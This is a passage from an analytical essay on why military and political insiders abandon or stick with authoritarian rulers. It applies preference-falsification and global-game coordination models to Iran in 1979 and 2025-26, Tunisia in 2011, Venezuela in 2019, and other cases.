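Kuran dates the start of the trouble to when the shah relaxed his rule. To avoid appearing to yield to President Jimmy Carter's pressure over human rights, the shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians brought before military tribunals. Demonstrations had begun by September 1977 and grew through 1978. The army used force against them that year, and in November the shah appointed a military government, which failed to restore order. A review of Kurzman's book on Danny Reviews lists the shah's illness and lack of leadership among the reasons for this failure, and Kuran adds that the shah's hesitation to use force made joining the opposition more attractive.

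Desertions rose over the winter, and some soldiers joined the protesters, according to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine. The shah left Iran on 16 January 1979. Khomeini returned on 1 February and named the head of a rival government a few days later. For about a week, that government existed alongside the one the shah had left behind. On 9 and 10 February, air force technicians in Tehran revolted and, joined by armed civilians, fought Imperial Guard troops. On 11 February the senior commanders declared the armed forces neutral and ordered their men back to barracks, which ended the old government.

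The evidence that Iranians were disaffected before the crisis mostly concerns civilians. Some high-level bureaucrats criticised the shah's lavish celebration of 2,500 years of monarchy, but only among family and close friends. Several clerics who became prominent after the revolution had been restrained in their criticism until shortly before it, and some had even worked for organisations linked to the government. The shah saw little of this disaffection. *The Persians*, a history of Iran, describes a system in which nobody, however senior, could criticise his policies, so he judged his popularity from flattering reports and stage-managed demonstrations. There is a fair case that the crisis revealed existing disaffection among bureaucrats and clerics, but we can't assume the same of soldiers, whose work, pay and discipline were different.

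Khomeini behaved as if the soldiers were open to persuasion. He told his followers that the army only looked loyal, because its men were the brothers of the strikers and demonstrators. He also urged them not to fire back: "Do not attack the army in its breast, but in its heart." He had good reason to claim that soldiers sympathized with the protesters whether or not they did, since people who believed him would expect less resistance and protest more readily. His appeals therefore don't prove that he knew of hidden sympathy in the ranks. They could also have created sympathy, if a conscript who had never thought much about the shah found himself facing a crowd that refused to treat him as an enemy.

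The rising desertions are also hard to interpret. A conscript who left in January may have disliked the shah since his call-up, been sickened by an order to shoot, or had no strong view of the shah and simply not wanted to be in uniform when the army fell apart. The rise began before 16 January, so the shah's departure cannot have caused all of it. If a fixed group of disloyal soldiers had been waiting only for supervision to slacken, we might expect desertions to surge and then fall as fewer of them remained. A continuing rise suggests that something else kept changing. It could have been soldiers' opinions of the shah, but it could equally have been their estimates of how many others were leaving. In that case, Kuran's theory would explain the rise without anyone changing his mind about the shah.

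The air force technicians are better evidence of hidden disloyalty. They took up arms against troops on their own side while the outcome was still in doubt, which people who only want to join the winner seldom do. But they revolted 24 days after the shah left and more than a week after Khomeini returned, so they could have changed their minds during that time rather than finally acted on views they had been hiding.

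The commanders are the clearest case of change during the crisis. Their troops had used force for the shah in 1978, and they declared neutrality only after he had left the country and part of their own force was in open revolt. Once he left on 16 January 1979, they could no longer defend him in person, only the government he had left behind, and with troops who might not obey. Some commanders may have had private doubts for years, but this change in their situation can explain what they did without such doubts. The revolutionaries did not take the declaration as a late admission of sympathy either. *Khomeini's Incorporation of the Iranian Military* describes a purge of monarchists in the armed forces, followed by a second, ideological purge.

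### Telling revealed disloyalty from new disloyalty

Kuran's definition of a private preference suggests that the ideal evidence would be a secret ballot of Iranian officers in the summer of 1977. If those who later defected had already voted against the shah, the crisis revealed their disloyalty, but if they had voted for him, the crisis produced it. The wording of the question would matter, because an officer's opinion of the shah might not match his willingness to carry out orders. An officer who wished the shah gone would be privately disloyal in Kuran's sense, yet he might still intend to obey every order and never defect. A loyal officer who admired the shah might defect on the first day because he could not shoot at unarmed people.

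Nobody holds such ballots, but diaries, letters, intercepted conversations and police files can partly replace them if they date from before the crisis. Kuran hoped in 1989 that survey methods under development at the Allensbach Institute in Germany would let researchers track changes in private opinion. He also saw that announcing a regime's loss of hidden support might set off the revolution, or might prompt the government to prevent it.

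The order in which people defect also helps establish whether their disloyalty predates the crisis. If it does, the first to go should be those with earlier signs of it, such as a friend in the opposition or an old complaint about promotion. They should go when leaving becomes safer, even if they have no new grievance. If the crisis is producing the disloyalty, defections should follow particular experiences, above all an order to shoot, and should include people whom nobody had reason to doubt.

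Comparing units helps to separate these patterns. In Petrograd in February 1917, the regiments that normally protected the tsar were at the front, and new recruits, who were less well trained and closer in mood to the civilian population, had replaced most of them. The recruits' units fell apart when they met the crowds, but this isn't evidence that the tsar's regular guards had been secretly disloyal, because they were not there. In Iran, the most useful comparison would be between similar units that faced the crowds, some with orders to fire and some without. Comparing units in the streets with units in barracks would be less useful, because soldiers in the streets also learned more about how many people opposed the shah and had more chances to slip away.

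Some defectors would still fit neither description neatly. A colonel might have despised the shah for ten years and still been willing to fight for him until 16 January 1979. A secret ballot in 1977 would have shown his hostility but not his willingness to disobey, which developed only later.

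## Why each insider waits for the others

A colonel who despises the ruler may keep obeying him because he is unsure what his colleagues will do. If he refuses an order and most other officers refuse too, the ruler falls and the colonel is probably safe. If he refuses and the others obey, he may face a firing squad. The other officers have the same problem, and their decisions depend partly on what they expect him to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do.

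Kuran's thresholds describe the same dependence, but the people in his ten-person example respond to a level of opposition they can see. An officer who must decide tonight whether to obey an order he expects at dawn usually can't see what his colleagues have decided, so he has to guess, and he knows they are guessing about him too.

### Private knowledge and common knowledge

Suppose ten colonels have each heard in confidence that the presidential guard will not fire on protesters. Each may think that nobody else has heard, and so expect the other nine to obey as usual. Then someone announces the news at a dinner with all ten present. They learn nothing new about the guard, but each now knows that the others know. The announcement has made the news common knowledge, which means that everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

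A television broadcast can make a fact common knowledge across a whole country, because each viewer can assume that his colleagues are watching or will soon hear about it. When an officer openly refuses an order on a parade ground, his refusal becomes common knowledge there, but the ruler may still keep the news from the next garrison. A crowd in the capital works more like a broadcast, because an officer who sees a full square learns that many people oppose the ruler and that every other officer in the city has seen the same thing.

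Sudan in 2019 may be an example. The sociologist Gallopin recounts in *If a Dictator Rises* that scattered protests went on for more than three months without large-scale defections. On 6 April the opposition converged on the military headquarters for a sit-in, and on the second day soldiers protected the demonstrators from loyalist militias. Within a week the military and security services had turned against the president, Omar al-Bashir. But the sit-in also brought scattered protesters together, so the size of the crowd may have mattered more than its visibility to every officer.

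### A simple global game

A global game is a coordination game in which each player has a slightly different reading of the situation. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the idea in 1993, and *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) sets out the general theory. The version below applies it to officers.

Suppose many officers carry equal weight, have the same payoffs and choose simultaneously whether to obey or defect. Let θ be the share of them who must defect for the regime to fall, so a high θ means a strong regime. Each officer's payoff depends on his own choice and on whether the regime falls.

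| | Regime falls | Regime survives |
|---|---|---|
| He defects | b | −c |
| He obeys | −d | 0 |

Here b is the defector's reward, c his punishment, and d what a loyalist loses under the new government. If everyone knew θ exactly and it lay between 0 and 1, either all the officers would obey or all would defect, because each would do best to act as he expected the others to act. The model could not be used to predict which would happen.

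The prediction becomes definite once each officer sees only his own reading of θ, which contains a small error. An officer whose reading is below zero thinks the regime is finished even if everyone obeys, so he defects whatever he expects of the others. An officer whose reading is slightly above zero expects many of his colleagues to have readings below zero and defect, so he defects too. The same reasoning then applies to officers with slightly higher readings, and so on upwards. The opposite reasoning starts with officers who think the regime would survive even if everyone defected, and who therefore obey, and it continues downwards. Morris and Shin prove that the two meet at a single cutoff, below which officers defect and above which they obey.

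We can find the cutoff by looking at the marginal officer, whose reading is exactly on it. He cannot tell whether his reading is high or low compared with everyone else's. If errors are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05 and he reads 0.30, the true θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35. If it is 0.25, all his colleagues have lower readings than his. If it is 0.30, half of them do, and if it is 0.35, none do. He therefore treats every share of defectors from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Morris and Shin show that this also holds for other patterns of error. It holds exactly if officers start with no idea of θ, and approximately if they have some idea but their readings are very accurate.

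If every share is equally likely, the chance that at least θ of the officers defect is 1 − θ. The marginal officer is indifferent between defecting and obeying, so

(1 − θ)b − θc = −(1 − θ)d.

Solving for θ gives the cutoff, and the regime falls when

θ < (b + d) / (b + c + d).

If, purely for illustration, b = 2, c = 8 and d = 0, the cutoff is 2/10, or 0.2. A regime that would fall if half its officers defected (θ = 0.5) is then safe. If their readings are accurate, all the officers obey, although each would be better off by 2 if they all defected. If d rises to 10, perhaps because the opposition has begun to threaten the ruler's servants with prison, the cutoff rises to 12/20, or 0.6. The same regime then falls because obeying has become riskier, even though defectors have no more to gain than before.

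Hatred of the ruler makes little difference to whether an officer abandons him, because the officer would enjoy the ruler's fall just as much if his colleagues brought it about without him. Suppose that each officer values the ruler's fall at 5, whatever he does himself. In the first example, this raises b from 2 to 7 and lowers d from 0 to −5, so b + d remains 2 and the cutoff remains 0.2. Disgust at carrying out an order does matter, because an officer can avoid it by refusing. If shame lowers his payoff from obeying by 3 whatever the outcome, the cutoff rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A president may therefore be safer with officers who detest him than with officers who admire him but cannot bear to shoot students.

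Officers could try to solve the problem by asking one another what they think, but a colleague may be an informer or may not answer honestly. Morris and Shin use a two-player example to show that players cannot fully trust each other's reports if each gains from the other taking the risk, even when he holds back himself. Officers know that a colleague who wants others to topple the ruler has a reason to exaggerate the regime's weakness.

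The formula holds only if defecting becomes more attractive as more officers defect, and some readings are extreme enough to settle an officer's choice on their own. Private readings must also be accurate compared with the information that everyone shares. If officers rely mainly on the same public news, the model can again have two self-fulfilling outcomes.

### What insiders learn from a protest

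Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, use a global game to link two coordination problems, one among citizens who might protest and one among members of the elite who might stage a coup. Both groups face the same leadership. Each citizen knows something about the regime's strength, and the size of a protest reflects what they know collectively. Insiders can therefore learn about the regime's strength from the size of the crowd, and each knows that the other insiders have seen it too.

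This second piece of information makes insiders respond more strongly than the news alone would justify. Casper and Tyson call this overreaction, but it is rational. A general with a reliable police report that the crowd will go home on Friday still has to consider colleagues who have seen the crowd but not the report. Morris and Shin use the same reasoning to explain why financial markets react sharply when central bankers repeat what everyone already knows.

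If publicity matters this much, protests should lead to more coups where the press is free to report them. Casper and Tyson found this pattern in their data. It supports the theory only indirectly, because countries with a free press differ from others in many ways and a coup is only one kind of defection. Protests may also encourage plotters without helping them coordinate. Johnson and Thyne, in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, agree that protests make coordination easier, but argue that protests also show the regime to be illegitimate and make foreign governments less likely to punish the plotters. In the simple model, lighter punishment would lower c and raise the cutoff, even if officers learned nothing about one another.

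Rulers can also spend money on propaganda that makes the regime look harder to overthrow than it is, as *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2011) models. But a ruler gains little by reassuring only his own side. *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* (Tyson and Smith 2018) models a regime's supporters and opponents together, with each group watching for signs of what the other will do. In this model, public news changes both groups' behaviour equally, even if the supporters have much better private information. A security chief may know that the president has not fled, but he still has to prepare for what people who believe the rumour will do.

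### Tunisia, 14 January 2011

Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali had ruled Tunisia since 1987. After a month of protests, 125 people were dead, 96 of them shot by the security forces, and on 13 January he admitted mistakes on television and promised not to stand for another term. He left the country the next day. *How Erroneous Beliefs Trigger Authoritarian Collapse* (Wolf, 2024) reconstructs what happened from 206 court statements and 99 interviews, and concludes that neither Ben Ali nor the people around him had expected him to go. The French news site Mediapart also turned a military court file of more than 1,200 pages into a detailed chronology, which appeared in Spanish as Rebelión's *Túnez, 14 de enero de 2011*.

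Around noon the Trabelsis, the family of Ben Ali's wife, went to the airport in Tunis. Many Tunisians hated them for their corruption, and pictures of them in the VIP lounge spread on social media. Colonel Samir Tarhouni, who led the police Antiterrorism Brigade, drove to the airport without orders and stopped them from leaving.

Wolf and Rebelión give different reasons for what Tarhouni did. In Wolf's account, Tarhouni's wife, who worked at the airport, told him at about 16:30 that Ben Ali was on the presidential plane, and he concluded that the regime was about to collapse. In Rebelión's chronology, he set out with eleven men at 14:25 because an airport policeman had told him that the family was leaving. In his own public account, in The National's *Colonel recalls former Tunisian leader Ben Ali clan's arrest*, an airport official also alerted him to the family's departure. The earlier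 time fits better with other testimony, according to which the defence minister, Ridha Grira, was already sending helicopters by 15:55 to fetch special forces who could free the relatives.

The timing affects how well Tarhouni fits the model. If Wolf is right, Tarhouni was like an officer with a reading below zero, who defects because he thinks the regime is finished anyway. If Rebelión's chronology is right, he correctly believed that the president's relatives were escaping and was angry enough to act without knowing whether anyone would join him. He would differ from the model's officers in his payoffs, and the first mistaken belief Wolf attributes to him would not be needed to explain what he did.

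False reports spread after that. According to General Rachid Ammar, the army chief of staff, Grira told him at 16:23 that the brigade had joined Islamists and taken the family hostage. The presidential guard heard over the radio that thousands of people were about to storm the palace. The broadcaster Al Arabiya says the guards also received reports of attacks from the sea and the air, and had orders to target any military helicopter that tried to land there. Some guards abandoned their posts. That afternoon, the army was using helicopters to bring in troops to rescue the president's in-laws.

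Ben Ali accompanied his wife and children to a nearby military air base at about 16:30, intending to see them off and return to the palace. The special forces landed there shortly before 17:00. When Tarhouni saw the helicopters, he put his men in defensive positions and phoned Colonel Larbi Lakhal, who commanded the National Guard's special unit. Lakhal brought men assigned to protect the palace, and a police rapid-intervention unit also came. On this chronology, the revolt grew partly because the rescue mission led Tarhouni to call for help.

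Gallopin writes that Tarhouni won over the two units by pretending to act on orders, but in the version of the call that Lakhal gave investigators, Tarhouni simply asked him to come and help stop the family. According to Gallopin, the other commanders stayed with Tarhouni after discovering the deception because turning on him would have meant fighting fellow officers. Officers who fear such fighting have more to lose whichever side they choose. Raising both c and d by 10 in the first numerical example to reflect this moves the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.4.

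The three colonels asked for national television to film them handing the Trabelsis over to the army. A broadcast would have made it hard for their superiors to deny the arrests or quietly reverse them, and every other officer would have known what had happened. According to Wolf, Tarhouni wanted to arrest only the Trabelsis. But before any broadcast, Ammar told Ali Seriati, the head of presidential security, that more units had joined the revolt. Beside the plane, Seriati told Ben Ali that he could no longer guarantee the president's safety in Tunisia. Ben Ali took off at 17:47, expecting to return once his men had dealt with the rebels.

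At the palace, Colonel Sami Sik Salem heard that the president had gone and could not reach Seriati. Seriati's deputy advised him to find somewhere to hide. Salem instead called the prime minister, Mohamed Ghannouchi, told him the president had fled, and sent an armoured car to fetch him. At 18:45 Ghannouchi announced on television that he was taking over as interim president. Wolf notes that the constitutional article Ghannouchi cited allowed only the president to delegate that power. But by then Tunisians were celebrating Ben Ali's escape, and his ministers would have made themselves targets by insisting that he was coming back.

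Flight data show that Ben Ali made a five-minute call to Grira from the plane at 18:46. Al Arabiya reports that he also spoke to Ghannouchi and Ammar during the flight. These officials knew more about his plans than the crowds did, but they still acted on the public version of events, much as Tyson and Smith's model predicts. Wolf contrasts Ben Ali's public silence with Turkish president Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's response to the attempted coup of 2016. Erdoğan addressed the country live from a mobile phone while some opponents were already cheering his supposed escape. Wolf thinks a similar message, sent at once, might have helped Ben Ali.

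Wolf argues that Tarhouni's revolt did not set off a cascade of defections. That is true of the ministers and generals, who tried to stop him, but it does not fit the testimony about the two units that joined him. Gallopin concludes that long-standing grievances explain little about mutinies like this one. The speed of events partly supports this conclusion, since the units' grievances can't have changed much between lunch and five o'clock. But Lakhal may have come so quickly because he already resented the Trabelsis, and without evidence from before that afternoon we can't rule this out.

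### Did the army chief refuse to fire?

In the best-known story about Tunisia's uprising, Ammar refused an order to shoot protesters. *The Army's Decision to Repress* uses game theory to explain why the army put down a revolt in the Gafsa mining region in 2008 but refused to repress in 2011. It treats the army's support for the population as a strong signal to protesters and foreign allies. Croissant and colleagues classify Tunisia as a loyalty shift, which fits this story.

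Wolf found no evidence that the army sided with the protesters. Soldiers killed some of them, though Ben Ali relied more on other forces for the worst of the repression. Eleven days after Ben Ali left, General Ammar told a court that he had supported Ben Ali throughout, even though saying so was unlikely to make him popular at the time. Ben Ali also called Ammar from the plane to ask when he should return, which suggests he did not think Ammar had deserted him. Holmes and Koehler likewise reject what they call the "defection narrative".

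Rebelión's chronology does include a refusal. Ammar said that Grira ordered him at about 18:00 to kill Tarhouni, Lakhal and their men, and that he refused because an attack would end in a bloodbath. But the order was to attack armed colleagues at an airport, and Ben Ali had already left. The evidence is also mostly Ammar's word. Grira denied even knowing that anyone had seized the family. Ammar said the interior minister was listening on speakerphone to the earlier call at 16:23, but the minister said he had not heard what was said.

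If Wolf is right, Tunisia probably should not count as a loyalty shift as Croissant and colleagues define it. There would then be no loyalty shifts among the eight armies in the endgames of 2011 to 2014.

### Rank and command

The simple model treats a lieutenant in a supply depot and the chief of staff as equals. It also assumes that each chooses alone, although soldiers work in units and a commander's order can move hundreds of men at once. These are serious objections to using the formula to predict when a particular army will defect, because no single θ can describe both how many officers must leave and which ones.

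The basic reasoning still works if the players are commanders who bring their units with them. In Morris and Shin's simplest example, the cutoff is the same for two players as for infinitely many. The commanders can also differ in weight. Suppose that θ is 0.5 and the cutoff is 0.2, so everyone obeys. A general whose troops make up 40 percent of the army then publicly refuses, and his troops follow him. The ruler now falls if another 10 percent of the army defects, which is about 0.17 of the remaining 60 percent. That is below the cutoff, so the rest defect too. If the general had brought only 30 percent, the ruler's fall would have required another 20 percent out of the remaining 70, or about 0.29, and the others would have kept obeying.

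Tyson and Smith give the regime's supporters a different weight from its opponents and find that a large enough difference can make several self-fulfilling outcomes possible again. Adding rank therefore makes the model more realistic, but it may no longer predict a single outcome.

Command also affects what soldiers expect of one another. A soldier who receives an order can infer that those around him have received it too and will probably carry it out. If Gallopin is right about the deception, Tarhouni used this expectation by presenting his mutiny as an instruction from above. Rulers can use it as well. During the Tiananmen Square protests in Beijing in 1989, some soldiers fraternised with demonstrators and some officers publicly condemned martial law, but no officer led an open rebellion. The first deployment failed and the troops withdrew. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's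 *When Militaries Turn Against Authoritarians* (2025), China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, then signalled unmistakably that he would crush the protests. The authorities brought in troops from remote regions and indoctrinated them intensively, so that all of them would expect the protests to fail.

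## Which crises loosen loyalty and which do not

The common claim that insiders abandon a regime when it is weak is useful only if weakness is defined by something other than the abandonment itself. An outsider should have been able to date the moment of weakness at the time, without knowing what any general would do next.

In the Philippines in 1986, Ferdinand Marcos's defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and a senior general, Fidel Ramos, broke with him on 22 February, two days before the White House publicly called for a transition. Accounts of Marcos's fall often list the loss of American support among its causes, which can obscure this order. Washington's open break can't explain those first two defections, though it may explain some later ones and Marcos's decision to leave.

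A moment of weakness is best defined as an event that reduces a ruler's ability to pay, protect or punish the people who serve him, or that makes his orders much harder to carry out. Observers must also be able to date the event by evidence other than defection. Examples include a missed payday, a ruler's stroke and the loss of a city. "A collapse of authority" does not qualify, because observers usually infer it from disobedience.

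Loyalty also depends on whether only the ruler is weak or the whole regime is. A simple test is whether a successor from the same circle would inherit the problem. He would inherit an empty treasury, for example, but not his predecessor's illness. Algeria's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, had a stroke in 2013 and seldom appeared in public afterwards, yet the army left him in office for six more years. The army chief, Ahmed Gaïd Salah, called for the Constitutional Council to declare him unfit only after huge crowds protested in early 2019 against the president's bid for a fifth term. Bouteflika resigned a week after Gaïd Salah's call, and the generals, who had abandoned him to save the regime, stayed in place.

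### Five kinds of crisis

**Protest too large to stop without mass killing.** Police can disperse a small crowd with batons and arrests. Against a very large one, the ruler must either retreat or order his forces to shoot, and some men who are willing to beat protesters will not shoot them. But the size of the crowd does not determine whether troops will obey. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched past thousands of East German police, militiamen and soldiers, who let them through. Four months earlier, the Chinese government had faced crowds at least as large and found units that would shoot. Armies used force in 19 of the 40 endgames.

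**A ruler who is ill, absent or bargaining over his own exit.** Loyalty depends partly on the ruler's promises about the future, which he cannot guarantee if he may soon be gone. In the previous section's game, with a reward of 2 for successful defectors and a punishment of 8 for failed ones, halving the expected punishment raises the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.33. The cutoff stays at 0.2 if officers expect the next ruler to punish them just as harshly. Illness should therefore matter most where power is personal and the succession is unsettled. Bouteflika's six quiet years in office while ill suggest that illness alone does little to weaken loyalty.

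A soldier who has not been paid for months gives up less by leaving, and he may need to leave to feed his family. In Côte d'Ivoire in December 1999, a mutiny over back pay turned within two days into a coup against President Henri Konan Bédié. But when unpaid paratroopers in Zaire mutinied in September 1991, they looted the capital, and President Mobutu Sese Seko, who had kept paying his presidential guard, held on until 1997. Unpaid wages seem to predict looting, desertion and poor fighting better than they predict soldiers siding with the opposition, and a ruler who finds the money can often end the unrest.

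Defeat in war destroys loyal units and sends armed, angry men home. After the US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, retreating soldiers joined an uprising in Basra, and rebels soon held most of the country's provinces. Republican Guard divisions that had survived the war then crushed the uprising. Both groups of soldiers had served Saddam Hussein in the same war, so defeat alone cannot explain who turned on him.

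**Loss of a foreign backer.** Afghanistan's communist president, Mohammad Najibullah, stayed in power for three years after Soviet troops left in February 1989, longer than most observers expected, because Moscow kept sending money, fuel and weapons. That aid stopped at the start of 1992. Within three months his most important militia commander, Abdul Rashid Dostum, had turned against him, and his government fell in April. These events suggest that a backer's money matters more than its soldiers, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Najibullah also announced in March that he would step down under a United Nations plan, so his supporters were losing Soviet aid and their president at the same time.

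Several crises often occur together, as they did in Syria in 2024, so it is hard to attribute a loss of loyalty to any one of them.

### Iran's protests and the January killings

Iran went through several of these crises within a year, and no senior commander is known to have changed sides. Protests began on 28 December 2025 over soaring prices and a collapsing currency, spread to more than 200 cities and turned against clerical rule. They grew sharply on 8 January, after a call from Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, and the government cut off the internet. The next day, Hafezi (2026) reported in *Iran's rulers face legitimacy crisis amid spreading unrest* that the clerical establishment appeared unable, for now, to tackle the unrest. The definition requires this kind of evidence, a judgement of weakness made before anyone knew how the security forces would behave.

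Iran's security forces behaved with extreme violence. Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* (2026) cites health ministry sources for at least 3,379 protester deaths between 8 and 12 January alone, and calls its total an absolute minimum. On 21 January the government put the death toll at 3,117, a figure that Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) disputes. An Iranian official had already told Reuters that at least 5,000 people had died, including about 500 members of the security forces, according to Daily Sabah's *Death toll dispute deepens as Iran says 5,000 died in protests* (2026).

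Other estimates are much higher. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) cites a human rights news agency that had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating another 17,091. Mai Sato, the UN special rapporteur on human rights in Iran, said reports she had received suggested the toll might reach tens of thousands. Euronews (2026) quoted a surgeon in France, in touch with hospital sources, who put the number at 22,000 or more. The broadcaster Iran International claimed more than 36,500 deaths for 8 and 9 January alone, according to Prothom Alo's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000*. The lower figures mostly cover deaths that someone registered or documented, so they leave out people whose families buried them quietly. The highest are based on medical contacts and undisclosed documents, which outsiders could hardly check during the blackout. The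 true figure is probably well above the government's, but nobody has established it. The dispute matters less for the question of loyalty, since even Iran Human Rights' minimum implies that forces kept shooting for days.

Fox News (2026) carried a claim by the Iran Human Rights Society that a court had sentenced a young soldier, Javid Khales, to death for refusing to fire. The US State Department condemned the sentence, but its statement, in Iran International's *US condemns death sentence for Iranian soldier who refused to fire* (2026), relied on "reports", so it does not independently confirm the claim.

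Observers found almost no sign of disloyalty higher up. Nakhoul (2026), in *Why Iran’s clerical regime still holds as protests rage*, reported no sign of fracture in the security elite on 13 January. *Mass Protests in Iran*, by the Polish research institute PISM, reported no visible divisions among officials and clerics, unlike in 2009. *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, by the London defence institute RUSI, found few credible indicators of high-level defection and limited evidence that the authorities had needed to rely heavily on elite units rather than ordinary ones.

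This record is weaker evidence about the regular army than it seems, because the soldiers most likely to refuse an order to shoot protesters may not have received one. Giustozzi, in *Not on the brink*, thought a split was most likely in the army, which had never been as loyal as the Revolutionary Guards, the separate force that protects the regime. But according to Good Authority's *Why Iran’s conscript army didn’t side with protesters* (2026), the government seemed hesitant to send the army against protesters and used it to secure some locations while other forces did most of the shooting.

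### War, and the collapse that did not come

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Donald Trump said the war would pave the way for Iranians to rise up. But American intelligence agencies had concluded earlier that month that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign would be likely to bring in a new government, even if the leadership was killed (Fortune, 2026).

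All Israel News' *Defections within Iran’s security forces creating ‘critical mass’ for rapid regime collapse* (2026) quoted Maneli Mirkhan, an activist with the opposition group DORNA Iran, who saw the first signs of defection in the middle ranks. She said some officers of the Basij militia were throwing away their phones so that their commanders would think they were dead, and that once defections reached a critical mass, "the collapse can come overnight". The Zambian Observer's *Iran’s Security Forces Cracking* repeated claims from the exile newspaper Kayhan London that desertions were rising sharply, deserters were being executed and soldiers had gone unpaid for months, but it gave no figures or named witnesses.

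Some of these stories may be true, since frightened men do desert under bombardment, but the forecast was wrong. After nearly two weeks of bombing, US intelligence reports consistently found that the regime was in no danger of collapse, according to L'Orient Today's *US intelligence says Iran government is not at risk of collapse* (2026). By then Khamenei's son Mojtaba had succeeded him. A ceasefire in April paused the fighting after five weeks. In June, Al-Monitor's *Iran war leaves Islamic republic intact and opponents divided* (2026) found the exiled opposition more divided than before the war and dissidents inside Iran facing a new wave of repression.

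The bombing also removed one threat to the regime by clearing protesters from the streets. Vali Nasr, an Iranian-American scholar whom Nakhoul interviewed in January, had said that success would require crowds to stay in the streets much longer and part of the security forces to defect. Mirkhan herself said that gathering was not effective under the bombs, and The Times of Israel's *Protesters rally in southwestern Iran after 13 refinery workers killed* (2026) reported that the start of the war quickly ended the protests still simmering. Two crises at once may put less pressure on insiders than either would alone.

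The regime is still in danger. A June accord failed to settle the conflict, and the memorandum between the two governments lapsed in August, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran dit n'avoir « plus rien à discuter » avec les États-Unis* (2026). An American naval blockade continues. By the end of November, AP's *War-weary Iranians face cuts in electricity, heating gas and even bread* (2026) reported regular power cuts in Tehran and a dollar trading at 3 million rials, about twice its price in early January. Hundreds of people protested in the town of Abdanan on 17 November. Iran's ruler, Mojtaba Khamenei, had still not appeared in public when DW's *Iran at war* (2026) reviewed the first hundred days. Despite these pressures, there is still no public sign that Iran's commanders are leaving.

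### Why an attack can split insiders or unite them

An outside attack can split insiders by killing the people who would punish defectors and by making the ruler look like the main obstacle to peace. Michael Pregent, a former US intelligence officer, made this case to All Israel News, arguing for removing enough commanders that the lower ranks see the system collapsing, then offering them amnesty if they defect.

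In the simple game, the amnesty matters more than the bombs. A threatened loss of 10 for loyalists alone raised the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.6. If officers expect the same loss even after defecting, the defector's reward drops from 2 to −8 and the cutoff returns to 0.2. An air strike on a barracks kills waverers along with loyalists. An amnesty also has to come from someone who can enforce it, and in March 2026 nobody in Tehran could have protected a colonel who accepted one. The exiles were quarrelling, and neither attacking government was willing to send troops.

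Italy in 1943 is the best example of insiders splitting from a ruler under foreign attack. Allied troops landed in Sicily on 10 July. Two weeks later, Benito Mussolini's Fascist Grand Council voted against him, and the king dismissed him and had the police arrest him. Unlike Iranian insiders, the Italians faced an approaching army that could remove them and had a king who could give legal orders in Mussolini's place.

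The evidence that the war united Iran's regime is suggestive but weaker than it sounds. In Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026), a senior European official briefed by his country's intelligence agency said the war had rallied power around the most hardline figures. Foreign Affairs' *Парадокс иранской мощи* (2026), the Russian version of an essay on Iran's power, makes a similar argument but adds that the war did not rally Iranian society around the regime. The claim that the bombing failed to split the security forces is well supported. But they had already held together in January, before the war, so showing that the bombing united them would require evidence of earlier divisions that then closed.

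Fear may also explain some of the unity. Factions argued over the talks with Washington, as Al-Monitor's *'Pragmatists' vs 'hardliners'* (2026) reported in June, and the parliament's speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, suffered politically for his part in them. "Everyone is scared of being the softest hardliner," Alan Eyre, a former US diplomat, told Reuters for the Khaleej Times story. If he is right, some insiders who want a deal are pretending not to, and the leadership is less united than it looks, though wanting a deal is far from disobeying an order.

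### Venezuela, 30 April 2019

In Venezuela, the opposition believed that officers had already promised their support, so it did not wait for a crisis to loosen their loyalty. The regime was plainly weak. Prices were doubling every few weeks, blackouts had paralysed the country in March, the United States had sanctioned the state oil company, and more than 50 governments had recognised the opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro. Hundreds of soldiers and police had already crossed into Colombia.

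At dawn on 30 April, Guaidó appeared near an air base in Caracas with a few dozen soldiers and called on the armed forces to join him. Leopoldo López, an opposition leader whose guards had let him leave house arrest, stood beside him. That afternoon John Bolton, the US national security adviser, said publicly that the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, the head of the supreme court, Maikel Moreno, and the commander of the presidential guard, Iván Hernández Dala, had promised to help remove Maduro. None of the three did so, and the only senior security official who broke with Maduro was Manuel Cristopher Figuera, the head of the intelligence service. By evening, López was sheltering in a diplomatic residence, some of the soldiers had sought asylum at the Brazilian embassy, and Maduro was on television with Padrino at his side.

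The three men may never have meant to defect and were only drawing out the opposition's plans, or they may have meant it and lost their nerve when they saw how few troops had turned up. The organisers later said they had moved a day early. That could have disrupted a real plan, but it would also be a convenient excuse for a failed one. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right. In either case, each man risked little by privately promising to defect while he waited to see what the others did, and once Bolton had named them, they had strong reasons to display their loyalty.

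Maduro's eventual removal shows that a regime can survive the loss of its ruler. American forces seized him in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with most of his government still in place. Nakhoul reported that some people in Washington and Jerusalem wanted to apply this "Venezuela model" to Iran by removing the leader and telling the rest of the state to stay in place and cooperate. When Khamenei was killed six weeks later, the rest of the state stayed in place but did not cooperate.

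### Crises in which nothing happened

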